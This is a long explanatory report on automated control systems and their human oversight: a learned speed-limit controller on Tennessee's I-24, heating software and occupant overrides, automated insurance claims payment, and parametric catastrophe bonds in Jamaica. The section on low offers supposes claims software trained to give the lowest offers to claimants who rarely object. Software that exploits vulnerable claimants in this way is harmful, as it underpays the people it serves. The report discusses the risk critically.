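The study's crash figures appear inconsistent. One table shows crashes falling from 2,750 to 2,330, while another shows them rising from 2,970 to 3,046, perhaps because the tables cover different stretches or dates. Gu and Han report that serious-injury crashes were 18.1% below the expected number, but their table lists 34 such crashes against an expected 29, which would be an increase. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor Reduced Overall* (2026) gives 18.1% as the fall in all crashes.

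The signs on I-24 probably prevented some rear-end crashes. A variable-limit system on I-95 in Virginia also reduced such crashes by 9%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026). But it is still unknown how much of the benefit on I-24 came from replacing hand-written rules with a learned controller.

The added safety may have come with longer journey times. Gu and Han found that peak-hour delay per mile rose by 9.8% eastbound and 41.4% westbound after the signs came into use. But traffic was growing and westbound journeys were already getting slower each year, so this before-and-after comparison can't prove that the signs caused the delay, either.

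Estimates of the project's value differ just as widely. The Tennessee Department of Transportation calculates a return of $4.98 per dollar, while Gu and Han calculate $1.13. They used different lifespans and discount rates. Another large difference is that the department counts one fatal crash as prevented each year, which it values at $13.2 million, or 44% of its yearly safety benefit. Gu and Han left out fatal crashes because there were too few to support any conclusion.

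The department did not want to switch the system off for a test, because drivers would have lost its benefits. It could still have kept the signs on and alternated the learned controller with the older program, as Peterborough did with its signal systems. With about 1,500 crashes a year on the road, such a test would take roughly two years to reliably detect a 10% difference in crashes, but only weeks to detect differences in the accuracy of warnings.

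### What the operators do

The decision software sets speed limits without human review but waits for approval to change signal timing. Zhang and colleagues report that it sends the limits to the control centre's software, which checks and posts them. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's report also lists speed limits among the decisions that the system makes, and lists changes to signal timing among those it recommends. One operator explained that emails go out to the municipalities, which confirm the timing changes. The federal summary could easily give the impression that an operator approves each speed limit, because it includes the limits among the "recommended actions" that the software provides to the control centre.

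Operators record incidents, enter lane closures and set lower maximums for special events. They also use the signs to spot crashes. In interviews that the department published, a morning-shift operator described noticing crashes because limits had dropped at an unusual time or place, often before the police had received a call. An evening-shift operator had set the screen to show only the signs with lowered limits. None of the four people interviewed described approving or changing a speed limit.

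Operators supervise the road much more than the controller. If the controller misses a queue, the sign there stays at 70 and does not appear on the filtered screen, so the operator may miss the queue too. Cameras and calls from the public provide some protection because they don't depend on the controller.

The department concludes that operators rarely modify or ignore the system's suggestions, but it gives no count and relies on staff saying that they usually get the response they expect. Only one of the four interviews includes answers about the decision software, and those answers concern the months before the learned controller took over. A log of every manual change to a limit or maximum, with the reason, would show how often operators step in and which of the controller's errors they catch.

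## Heating controlled by software and the occupant's say

How long people have to correct a bad decision by heating software depends on how fast the building cools. The occupant is most likely to notice the mistake but may not be able to change the temperature. A landlord, heat supplier or electricity company may control it, and each can gain by leaving a home cooler in winter or warmer in summer than the occupant wants.

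### Thermostats and heating curves

A thermostat set to 21°C might switch the heating on at 20.5 and off at 21.5. The gap keeps the boiler from switching on and off every minute, but the thermostat responds only after the room has cooled.

Weather-compensated control uses a heating curve to set the temperature of the water going to the radiators according to the temperature outside. For example, the curve might be a straight line from 35°C water when it is 15°C outside to 55°C water when it is −10°C outside. At 0°C outside, the water would be at 47°C.

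The curve limits what a tenant can do with the controls in the flat. If the landlord lowers it by five degrees, a radiator with its valve fully open is 21 degrees warmer than a 21°C room instead of 26, so it gives off roughly a quarter less heat. If the flat loses more heat than the radiator supplies, it will get colder however the tenant sets the valve. Finding out who decides the temperature therefore means checking who set the curve as well as who can use the thermostat.

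### How quickly a building cools

A simple model gives the indoor temperature *t* hours after the heating stops, ignoring heat from sunshine, people and appliances:

indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + starting difference × e^(−*t*/*τ*)

A building's time constant *τ* is the number of hours it takes, without heating, for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature to shrink to about 37% of its initial size. Heavy walls and good insulation make it longer. If a building with a time constant of 50 hours starts at 21°C and it is 0°C outside, the building cools to 21 × e^(−4/50), or about 19.4°C, after four hours without heat.

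| Hours without heat until the building reaches | 0°C outside | −10°C outside |
|---|---|---|
| 19°C | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 18°C | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| 16°C | 13.6 | 8.8 |

If the heating fails at 10 p.m. when it is 0°C outside, the building cools to 16°C shortly before noon. An alarm set at 19°C would go off at 3 a.m. and leave the landlord more than eight hours to send someone before the building gets that cold. An alarm set at 17°C would leave only three hours.

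Warming the building up again is slow too. If the heating is just powerful enough to hold 21°C when it is −10°C outside, it would need about seven and a half hours at full power to get from 19.4°C back to 21°C after the four-hour break with 0°C outside. Air warms faster than walls, so the occupant would probably feel some benefit earlier, but in this model a button that boosts the heating for an hour would add only about a quarter of a degree.

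Many homes cool faster. Mulayim and colleagues fitted a model to the 1920s house in Indiana where they compared two controllers. The model treats the air separately from the deeper parts of the building, which it keeps at 20.6°C. Their values imply that, with no other source of heat and 0°C outside, the air would cool from 21°C to 18°C in about two hours and twenty minutes, and to 16.6°C after four hours. The model suits only the first few hours, because the walls eventually cool too. A landlord can measure how quickly a particular building cools by recording the indoor temperature on a cold night with the heating off.

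### Putting a price on discomfort

Model predictive control uses a heat-loss model like these to plan ahead. In a common form, the program chooses the heating power for each hour of the next day so as to

minimise the sum of: electricity price × energy used + *w* × degrees away from the target

subject to three conditions: each hour's temperature must follow from the last according to the heat-loss model, it must stay between a minimum and a maximum, and the power must stay within what the equipment can deliver. The program carries out the first hour of the plan, measures the temperature and plans again.

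The weight *w* is the price of one degree of discomfort for one hour. If keeping a flat one degree warmer for an hour takes 0.1 kWh of electricity at €0.30 per kWh, the extra heat costs 3 cents. The program then lets the flat cool if *w* is 2 cents and keeps it warm if *w* is 5 cents. Few tenants would recognise that this number determines how warm they are.

In Indiana, the predictive controller recalculated its weight every 12 hours. It found the lowest value at which a standard formula predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be dissatisfied with the temperature, then multiplied that value by 1.1 for daytime and 0.2 for night. The engineers had tuned both factors by hand.

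The learning controller had a fixed weight of $3, while one degree of extra warmth in that house cost only a few cents an hour, so it should hardly ever have let the house fall below the target. Yet the house averaged 18.3°C under this controller, against an average target of 19.5°C. The controller used the $3 only to adjust a second set of weights each night, and it chose the temperature using that second set. A landlord who wants to know how a supplier's software trades comfort against energy should therefore ask for measured temperatures as well as the weight.

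The temperature range a heating controller is allowed to use often matters more than the target temperature. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a controller that could deviate from the target by one degree when people were at home and awake, and by two degrees at other times. The controller kept the temperature at the lowest permitted value most of the time. A tenant who accepts a range of 18 to 22°C can expect 18°C for much of the winter.

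Even the minimum temperature may not be a hard limit. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found that researchers often replace temperature limits with penalties, because a program with strict limits can't find a valid plan if, say, the house is already too cold. Most learning methods don't handle strict limits easily either. The Indiana team therefore added a guard that blocked thermostat settings below 17°C under both controllers. It limited the setting rather than the air temperature, so it could not have kept the house warm if the heat pump had broken down.

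Occupants could also limit discomfort directly. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) describes a controller that works to a budget of kelvin-hours. One kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour. In six-day runs in an occupied home, average discomfort ended close to the budget at two settings. The weather differed too much between runs to compare energy use. A budget is easier to understand than *w*, but average discomfort can stay within it despite one very cold evening, so the occupant still needs a minimum temperature.

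### From recommending to acting

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres, and operators checked each recommendation and carried it out. The operators found this too much work and asked whether they could get the savings without it. By 2018 the software was changing the settings directly every five minutes while operators supervised (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

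The data centre's cloud-based control software has eight safeguards. It discards actions whose effects it predicts with low confidence and checks the rest against the operators' limits. The data centre's local control system then checks them again. The cloud software and the site stay in constant contact, and the system is monitored for breaches. After a breach, it switches automatically to a neutral state, with a gradual handover to prevent sudden changes. The older rules remain available as a fallback, and operators can take over at any time. The engineers also restricted the software to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings.

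Gamble and Gao report savings of about 30%, up from 12% at launch. They measured the savings against the data centres' past performance, so other improvements may have contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source. The survey relies instead on a later trial by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane.

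*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The software had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings, such as temperatures. It could guarantee that it stayed within the action limits because it chose the actions, but how well it met the sensor limits depended on how well it could predict the readings.

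The building managers had never needed to write down their limits so exactly. Some combinations of limits left the software with no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that the older rules broke them too. Luo and colleagues spent a lot of time with Trane correcting the limits. An owner who buys such a system should budget for this work, because experienced staff may know dozens of limits that nobody has recorded.

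### What trials in real buildings found

Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers with 206 field tests of predictive and learned controllers. They judged that 71% of the papers used methods that could make the savings unreliable. In the remaining papers, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, with longer tests given more weight.

Two common faults were comparing a real building with a simulated baseline and testing for less than a week. If a controller lets a house cool for three days, heat stored in the walls keeps the rooms warm for part of that time, and the ordinary thermostat later has to replace that heat. Home tests shorter than a week reported average cost savings of 57%, compared with 22% in longer ones.

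Many researchers also controlled only part of a building. Khabbazi and Kircher simulated a controller that ran the heating in a quarter of a building's floor area over five cold days. Heating that quarter cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of 18%. But heat flowed into it from the rest of the building, where the bill rose by $1.21, so the whole building saved 62 cents, or about 1.5%. In a block of flats where each household pays for its own heat, the neighbours would have paid that $1.21.

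| Trial | Sample | Baseline | Energy saved | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulayim and colleagues, predictive controller | One occupied house, 23 days | 65 days with the ordinary thermostat, same winter | 18.1% | Average 19.1°C |
| Mulayim and colleagues, learning controller | Same house, 23 days two winters later | The same 65 days | 20.9% | Average 18.3°C; three reports of discomfort |
| Luo and colleagues | Two sites, three months each | Trane's rules, on alternate days | 9% and 13% | Kept within limits about as often as the rules did |

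The two savings figures from Indiana are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 4.4% to 30.9% for the predictive controller and 2.6% to 38.3% for the learning one. Both controllers also kept the house cooler than the baseline, which averaged 19.9°C. Part of the saving came from this lower temperature, and a landlord could get that part by turning down an ordinary thermostat. When the researchers adjusted for indoor temperature, the savings fell to 11.3% and 8.0%.

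Luo and colleagues had the fairer baseline because they alternated the two controllers, as Peterborough did with its traffic signals, and Trane had retuned its rules beforehand. They also left out the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other. However, the software saved less in hot weather and at high load, and the trials ran in the milder months, so savings over a full summer might be lower. Keeping within managers' limits also doesn't prove that occupants were comfortable.

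Larger reductions are possible when the aim is to move electricity use to another time. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?* (Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from four projects in California that used invented electricity prices. Predictive controllers cut the load they managed by 30% to 80% during six-hour periods of high prices. At six small commercial sites, the load fell by about 30% and costs by about 10%, with comfort the same or better. In one house, the load fell by 50% to 80%, but the controller also managed an electric car, a dryer and a dishwasher, which can run later without affecting the indoor temperature.

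Predictive control remains rare partly because each installation takes expert work. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that even one day of an engineer's time could cost more than $1,000, which equals several years of savings in a typical American home. Companies that manage thousands of homes with the same software have a better chance of recovering such costs, and some will want to decide when the heating runs.

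### Who sets the temperature

A landlord who includes heating in the rent saves money when a flat is cooler. The tenant has the opposite incentive and may open a window instead of turning the heating down. On a district heating network, the supplier sets the temperature of the water it delivers. Cooler water loses less heat in the pipes, but it can leave a customer with a lukewarm radiator and a thermostat that makes no difference. An electricity company gains most from switching off electric heating when demand is highest, which may be on the coldest evenings.

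Another party can reasonably choose when the heating runs if the occupant chooses the target and the lowest acceptable temperature. But people can't always predict what will feel comfortable. Two of the three reports of discomfort in Indiana came when the house was at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time of day. They needed to be able to change the schedule later, as well as have a say in the original one.

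An override also has to last long enough to warm the room. In the 50-hour building, an override that expires after an hour barely changes the temperature. The occupant would have to keep pressing the button all evening, and the log would record many overrides but little extra heat. An override should last until the occupant cancels it or until a time they have chosen.

### Locked thermostats in Colorado

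On 30 August 2022, customers of Xcel Energy, an electricity company in Colorado, could not turn up their air conditioning. It was about 32°C outside. One man's thermostat had locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) and showed a message about an "energy emergency", according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Xcel confirmed that 22,000 customers had been locked out for hours.

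All of them had joined a voluntary programme. The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) reports that they got a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year. In return, Xcel could adjust their thermostats on hot days. Customers could normally override the change, but not in an energy emergency. The television station WPXI reported that Xcel had never before blocked overrides in the programme's six years.

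Xcel could fairly say that customers had agreed to this. A power cut would also have switched off their air conditioning, along with everything else. But the override had worked for six years, so many customers had probably forgotten the exception or never noticed it.

Some customers reported indoor temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C). If their thermostats were also locked at about 79°F, the air conditioning should have been running well before their homes got that hot, unless it was broken or too weak for the heat. Either way, limiting the thermostat setting did not guarantee that the home would stay below a given temperature. A company that locks thermostats should monitor the indoor temperature and unlock the thermostat in any home that exceeds a set maximum. It should also limit how long a lock lasts, ask about medical needs in advance, and let customers end the lock during the emergency,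 even if they lose that year's payment.

It is unclear how many people wanted to override the thermostat changes. WPXI mentions thousands of customers trying to adjust their thermostats, but that figure may just be the number enrolled. Companies could resolve this kind of uncertainty by publishing how many customers override each event, how soon, and at what indoor temperature. A low override rate would be reassuring only if customers knew they could override, and companies should separately count events in which the override was disabled.

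### When everyone's heating comes back on

Thermostats normally switch heating on and off at different times in different homes. When a company turns many of them down and releases them together, most of the homes are below their target temperature at once, and their heating systems all draw full power.

Suppose 10,000 homes like the 50-hour building each have a heat pump that uses up to 3 kW, and that electricity use rises in proportion to heat. At 0°C outside, holding 21°C takes about 68% of full power, so the homes use about 20 MW. The company switches the heat pumps off for four hours. When it lets them run again, they use 30 MW, 50% more than before, for about seven and a half hours. If the shortage is not over when the heat pumps restart, the extra demand makes it worse.

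Releasing the homes in four groups an hour apart would make demand rise more gradually, but it would still reach 30 MW because the first group would still be recovering when the last one started. Staggering works better in homes that recover within minutes. For these homes, the company could instead limit each heat pump to 80% of its power. Demand would then peak at 24 MW, but the homes would need almost 18 hours to return to 21°C. Warming them to about 22.7°C beforehand would avoid the recovery but would raise demand before the event.

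Backup heaters can make the peak higher. The house in Indiana had electric resistance heaters that came on when the heat pump could not keep up. One morning, the learning controller avoided using them by raising the thermostat in two steps. A company that restores heat to thousands of homes should do something similar.

Prices can synchronise heating across homes even when no company sends a command. Khabbazi and Kircher's simulated controller sometimes preheated the building just before a large price rise. If thousands of homes had the same tariff and similar software, they would preheat at about the same time. Suppliers can reduce the effect by giving groups of customers slightly different price periods.

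### Rules in the EU and Britain

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1275 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes automation compulsory in many buildings. Carnero Melero, writing for the European heating and ventilation federation REHVA, lists the dates. Non-residential buildings with heating, cooling and ventilation systems above 290 kW needed automation and control systems by the end of 2024, and those above 70 kW need them by the end of 2029. Requirements for new homes apply from 29 May 2026, which the European Commission gives as the general deadline for putting the directive into national law.

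In February 2026 the standards body CEN published *Checklist of compliance of building automation with EPBD requirements*, which owners of non-residential buildings can use to check their systems. The Energy Performance of Buildings Directive (EPBD) covers these systems in an article whose stated purpose is to optimise energy use. An owner who has installed the required equipment still needs to decide who may change a room's temperature and for how long.

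Britain is introducing a licence for companies that remotely control appliances in people's homes. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) sets out the government's August 2026 decisions. The government planned to put the regulations before Parliament in autumn 2026, open licence applications in March 2027 and require a licence from March 2028. Electric heating appliances that go on sale from 31 December 2027 will need smart functions.

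According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the licence covers companies that create, change or time the signals, and companies that contract with customers for this service. It applies to the control of electric heating up to 45 kW and some other appliances, but not to occupants who control their own appliances. The government has proposed exempting companies that adjust appliances only for the customer's benefit and sell no services to the electricity system or wholesale traders.

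That exemption could cover a thermostat company that moves heating to cheaper hours, even if its software does so in 100,000 homes at the same minute. A landlord who lowers the temperature to save money also seems unlikely to need a licence. The licence is aimed at trade in flexible electricity use, so tenants will have to rely on their leases or other laws for protection against a cold flat.

The department estimates that a household with a heat pump could save more than £250 a year with a smart tariff and flexible use. Its calculation assumes that the heat pump is off at peak times. If the peak lasts from 4 to 7 p.m. and it is 0°C outside, the 50-hour building would cool from 21 to 19.8°C. By the earlier calculation, the air in the Indiana house would cool to about 17.4°C unless the occupants preheated it. Companies that advertise the saving should tell customers how cold their own homes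 are likely to get.

The licence conditions will include rules on letting customers leave a service and on keeping exit fees proportionate. Citizens Advice, a consumer organisation, told the government that customers also need a statutory independent advice service. The rules and the advice service would help customers who are unhappy with a contract, but a customer who is cold in the evening needs an override that works that same evening.

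## Insurance claims paid automatically

In straight-through settlement, a claim goes from report to payment with no human handling. If the software pays €200 too little, the policyholder may never notice, because the money arrives quickly and the claim looks finished. Such an error is harder to notice than a bad decision by heating software, which leaves someone cold the same evening.

### From first report to payment

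The software supplier SAS divides claims handling into intake, triage, investigation, adjudication and settlement. Software can take a claim through all five stages or pass it to a person at any point. Suppose a driver reverses into a post and reports a cracked bumper in the insurer's app.

The app has fields for when, where and how the damage happened, and for photographs. Where possible, claimants choose from fixed answers, because software can compare these with the policy more reliably than free text. In its *Annual Report 2025*, the Norwegian insurer Gjensidige attributes its automation to long-term work to simplify and structure its claim forms.

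The software then checks whether the policy was in force, whether it covers this kind of damage and how much of the cost the driver must pay. The form may not show whether every condition is met. For example, if the policy excludes paid delivery work and the driver mentions a parcel, a cautiously designed system refers the claim to a person.

After estimating the repair cost, the software calculates a fraud score, which measures how closely the claim resembles earlier fraudulent ones. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the score flags 70% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It then flags 140 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so nearly four in five flagged claims are honest. A high score is therefore a reason to look at a claim but a poor reason to refuse it. American home and car insurers use AI mainly to refer suspicious claims for investigation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's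 *NAIC*, which covers surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the joint body of US state regulators.

Finally, the software compares the amount with a payment limit and either pays or refers the claim. The American insurer Lemonade reports in its *Form 10-K* for 2025 that its chatbot takes 96% of first reports of claims and can pay in as little as two seconds. If the chatbot isn't authorised to settle a claim, or identifies a concern, it assigns the claim to a member of staff based on their specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule.

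### What photographs and car sensors can show

Software that prices damage from photographs typically identifies the damaged parts, judges whether each needs repair or replacement, and adds up the cost of parts, paint and labour. For the cracked bumper, that might be €400 for the part, €250 for paint and three hours' work at €80 an hour, or €890 in total. If the post also broke a parking sensor behind the bumper, which a photograph of the outside would not show, the real bill could be €1,490.

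How much this matters depends on what the insurer does with the estimate. A driver who accepts €890 in cash has to find the other €600. If the car goes to a workshop instead, the mechanic finds the broken sensor and the insurer can correct the amount. Gjensidige's image recognition system, launched in Norway in July 2025, assesses whether a part can be repaired and directs the customer to a suitable workshop. After a test with 2,000 customers, the company concluded that the system worked well, but its account of the test includes no error rate.

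Sensors in a car or phone can record the speed, direction and force of an impact, often before the driver reports anything. In its *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024), the EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, lists accident detection among the services that insurers offer with policies based on driving data. These readings can help confirm that a collision happened when the driver says it did. They are less reliable for estimating the repair cost, because the same impact can scratch a bumper on one car and break an expensive headlamp on another.

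Many insurers have kept a person involved in estimating losses from photos. In a survey of American home insurers, NAIC (2023) found that over 60% of the models that estimated losses from images only supported human decisions.

### How many claims a person sees

Each check has a setting that determines when a claim goes to a person. In an invented example, an insurer receives 1,000 claims. The software can't confirm cover for 100 of them, and another 100 have photographs too unclear for an estimate. The fraud score flags 5% of the remaining 800, which leaves 760. Half of those are below the €500 payment limit, so the software pays 380 claims and people handle 620.

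| Change to the settings | Paid by software | Seen by a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 620 |
| Fraud score flags half as many claims | 390 | 610 |
| Software accepts half of the unclear photographs | 404 | 596 |
| Payment limit rises to €1,000, which covers three-quarters of claims | 570 | 430 |

Raising the payment limit saves far more work than changing the fraud score, so a manager who is short of staff will probably raise the limit first. But a higher limit also increases the amount the insurer can lose on one mistaken payment. The pressure to raise it is greatest after a disaster. Storm Amy led to over 10,000 claims in Norway in October 2025, and customers with damaged roofs needed quick answers. An insurer can reasonably raise its limit in such a week, but it should decide beforehand who may do so, by how much, and when to restore the old limit.

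### Why published rates disagree

Lemonade automated roughly 55% of its claims as of the end of 2025. Gjensidige reports 67% for Norway in 2025 and aims for more than 70% in 2026. Software suppliers advertise rates from under a third to 90%, often without saying which claims they counted.

The same insurer could truthfully publish very different automation rates. Suppose its chatbot takes 960 of 1,000 first reports. Its software is allowed to settle 400 of the claims. It pays 300 of them, closes 50 without payment because the loss is too small, and refers 50 to staff, who also handle the other 600. The insurer could advertise 96% automated intake, 75% of eligible claims paid automatically, 35% of all claims closed automatically or 30% paid automatically. If the software's payments average €200 and the staff's average €2,000, the software pays out only about 4% of the money.

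The share of claims an insurer can settle automatically also depends on what it insures. Pet insurance is Lemonade's largest line, with $439 million in yearly premiums, according to Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q4 Net Loss of $21.7M as Customer Count Grows* (2026). Vets' bills are usually smaller and easier to check than claims for kitchen fire damage, which may partly explain Lemonade's automation rate. An insurer that mainly covers factories could have equally good software and settle almost no claims automatically.

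Even one company's figures may not be comparable over time. Gjensidige's *4th quarter 2020 results* (2021) put "claims straight-through processing" at 17%, although customers already reported 80% of claims digitally. The figure had reached 19% by mid-2021, and at the end of 2022 Gjensidige reported 59% for "automated claims processing". The company may have automated a great deal in those 18 months, or it may have broadened the definition when it changed the name.

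Surveys can also confuse readers when they count insurers instead of claims. *State of Claims Process Automation 2026*, by the insurance software supplier Adacta, covers 110 European insurers. Just over half automate 10% or less of their claims decisions, and only 8% automate more than half. The share of all claims that are automated could still be high if the largest insurers automate most of theirs. In a hypothetical market, nine insurers handle 20,000 claims each and automate 5%, while a tenth handles 800,000 and automates 70%. Software then settles 58% of all claims, although only one insurer in ten automates most of its own.

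Regulators have mostly asked insurers about their use of AI, which is not the same as paying claims automatically. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey* covers 193 American car insurers and predates August 2023. Of these, 135 used AI or machine learning in claims, but mostly to inform staff. Nine used it to approve claims and none to deny them. EIOPA found that 78 of 209 European insurers used AI in claims management in 2023, though some may have counted planned uses. A person made the final decision in most applications, but approving and denying claims was relatively highly automated.

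An insurer can automate payments without AI. For example, a fixed rule could pay every windscreen claim below €500 if the policy is active and the repairer is approved. Gjensidige planned to use a rule engine for automated claims in Denmark. A survey that counts only AI would miss these payments, so finding nine AI users among 193 insurers doesn't show that people approved nearly all the claims.

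Newer AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task, had little effect on automatic claims payment by early 2026, though that may change quickly. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* reports that the EIOPA survey, published in February, found 957 uses of generative AI, of which 84 involved agents, mostly at an early stage.

Anyone comparing insurers should ask how many claims each one received, how many it paid with no human handling and how many it closed without payment, broken down by product and amount. A regulator could require all insurers to use the same definitions.

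### Low offers

None of the 193 American car insurers used a model to deny claims, but 50 used one to determine settlement amounts. A model that sets the amount can underpay a claimant by €400 without denying the claim. The insurer then records the claim as paid and, if the claimant accepts the amount, also counts it as a successful automation.

Some low offers are mistakes, as with the broken sensor behind the bumper. Others could result from the goal the software is trained to meet. Suppose the real loss is €1,000 and the software offers €850. If eight claimants in ten accept and the other two object and get the full amount, the insurer pays €880 on average and saves €120 per claim. Software trained to settle as cheaply as possible may learn to make the lowest offers to people who rarely object, including those who urgently need the money.

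In its filing, Lemonade warns investors that its algorithms might overpay claims, and separately lists failure to pay accurately as a risk. The company aims to give leftover money to charities its customers choose. It expects this to weaken its own incentive to deny valid claims and customers' temptation to exaggerate their claims. The design is plausible, but Lemonade's expectation would need testing against its claims data.

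A driver who needs a car for work may sensibly prefer €850 today to €1,000 in six weeks, if the insurer explains the choice. German consumers appear divided about automated claims. In a poll by the digital industry association Bitkom, 48% wanted to handle claims entirely digitally, but a narrow majority were sceptical of fully automated processing, according to Euro Security's *Bitkom research* (2025).

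An insurer can keep automatic payments fast while reducing the risk of underpayment. It should base offers on the loss alone, never on a prediction of what the claimant will accept. Each offer should list parts, labour and deductions so that the claimant can compare it with a garage's quote. A claimant who has accepted the money should still be able to claim for hidden damage shown by a later invoice. The insurer should compare a sample of paid claims with the final repair bills.

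### When a measurement replaces the claim

Parametric insurance pays when a measured value crosses an agreed threshold, whatever the actual loss. Nobody estimates repair costs, which avoids disputes about them, and the software needs only a sensor reading and the contract to decide a claim.

A hypothetical flood policy pays £10,000 if a sensor in the hall reads at least 20 cm and £25,000 if it reads more than 50 cm. A flood ruins the floor and kitchen units, causing £15,000 of damage, but the sensor reads 18 cm, so the policy pays nothing.

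Human review would not help, because the sensor worked and the software applied the contract correctly. The household and the insurer determined this outcome when they agreed on a 20 cm threshold, perhaps without considering the damage 18 cm of water would do to the kitchen.

| Sensor reading | Damage | Payment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 cm | £15,000 | £0 | £15,000 too little |
| 21 cm | £4,000 | £10,000 | £6,000 too much |
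| 50 cm | £30,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 too little |
| 51 cm | £30,000 | £25,000 | £5,000 too little |

The risk of such a mismatch is called basis risk. Part of it comes from the steps in the payment scale, where a difference of one centimetre can change the payment by £15,000. A policy could instead pay £500 for every centimetre above 10, up to £25,000. At 18 cm it would pay £4,000, and a measurement error of one centimetre would cost either side at most £500. But the household would still be £11,000 short, because water depth is only a rough guide to damage.

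Distance from the rain gauge adds to the problem for farmers. Suppose a drought policy uses a gauge several kilometres away, and the farmer loses a harvest in ten years out of a hundred. The policy also pays in ten years, but only seven of those payments come in years when the harvest fails. In the three years when the harvest fails and the policy does not pay, the farmer has lost the crop and paid the premium, and is worse off than with no insurance. The three payments in good years do not make up for that if the family had to sell its animals to eat.

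### Two hurricanes in Jamaica

Jamaica has had one hurricane that narrowly failed to trigger a payout and another that triggered a full one. In 2024 the World Bank issued a catastrophe bond that gave the country $150 million of hurricane cover. Investors in such a bond earn a return on their money but lose some or all of that money if a qualifying disaster occurs.

The bond divided Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 areas. It paid only if a storm crossed one of them with a central air pressure below that area's threshold, as Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Dodge Losses After Beryl Hits Jamaica* (2024) explains. Lower pressure usually means stronger winds. The smallest possible payment was 30% of the cover, or $45 million.

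Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024. According to early analysis in *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, an article on the trade news site Artemis, the storm crossed two areas with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. Its pressure was 959 millibars when it was closest to the coast, above both thresholds, so the bond did not pay. The next area, which the storm did not cross, had a threshold of 960. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 km further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

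Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024) reports that the bond's failure to pay drew criticism, particularly because the authorities had declared the whole island a disaster area. The Bretton Woods Project objected in *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay despite devastation* (2024) that the trigger was extremely specific and that such bonds were earning investors about 15%.

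Meenan argues that Beryl was not a case of basis risk. The bond's designers expected it to pay about once in 42 years, but Beryl was only the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years relative to the size of the economy. Beryl cost the government an estimated $85 million to $200 million, and Jamaica had other money available, including $26.9 million from a regional insurance pool and a $207 million line of credit. The Jamaican Ministry of Finance's *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments* (2024) likewise explains that the bond was for a very intense hurricane making landfall.

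The comparison of storm frequencies is the strongest part of this defence, although 25 years is a short record. Jamaica could pay its bills with the other funds, but that does not show that the trigger was well designed. The payment scale also had a large step at the bottom. If Beryl had passed slightly further north, the damage would probably have risen gradually, but the payment would have jumped from nothing to $45 million.

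Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025 and triggered the full $150 million payout from the country's catastrophe bond (World Bank, 2025). The calculation agent confirmed the payment nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout* reports that the money was due by 1 December. The regional pool was faster, confirming $70.8 million for the cyclone within days and another $21.1 million for rainfall soon after, while officials were still assessing the damage, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025).

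In May 2026 Jamaica replaced the bond with a new one that provides $200 million of cover. The new bond has a 3.86% chance of paying in any year, or about once in 26 years, compared with 2.34% for the old one. Some of that increase may come from a change of risk modeller rather than easier triggers. Investors earn a risk margin of 6.75% a year, or $13.5 million, for cover with an expected payout of about $5 million a year. Jamaica is paying a high price for money it can get quickly after a rare disaster, and relies on reserves and credit for more common storms.

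### Who owns and checks the sensor

Under Jamaica's 2024 bond, the US National Hurricane Center reported the storm's path and pressure, and the company AIR Worldwide used those figures to calculate the payment. Because the payment did not depend on assessed damage, Jamaica could not increase it by exaggerating its losses, and investors could not dispute the cost of the damage.

The parties still need to agree on which version of a measurement counts. Artemis explains that some older bonds used storm data that meteorologists could revise weeks later, while Jamaica's used data available almost immediately. Artemis' *Jamaica cat bond price down slightly* reports that the bond's price still fell slightly after Beryl, perhaps because traders saw a small chance of a revision. Small revisions can matter when a storm is close to the trigger. Artemis' *Major hurricane Erick puts Mexico parametric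 Pacific coast IBRD cat bond on-watch* (2025) reports that in June 2025, early estimates put Hurricane Erick only a couple of millibars above the trigger for a Mexican bond.

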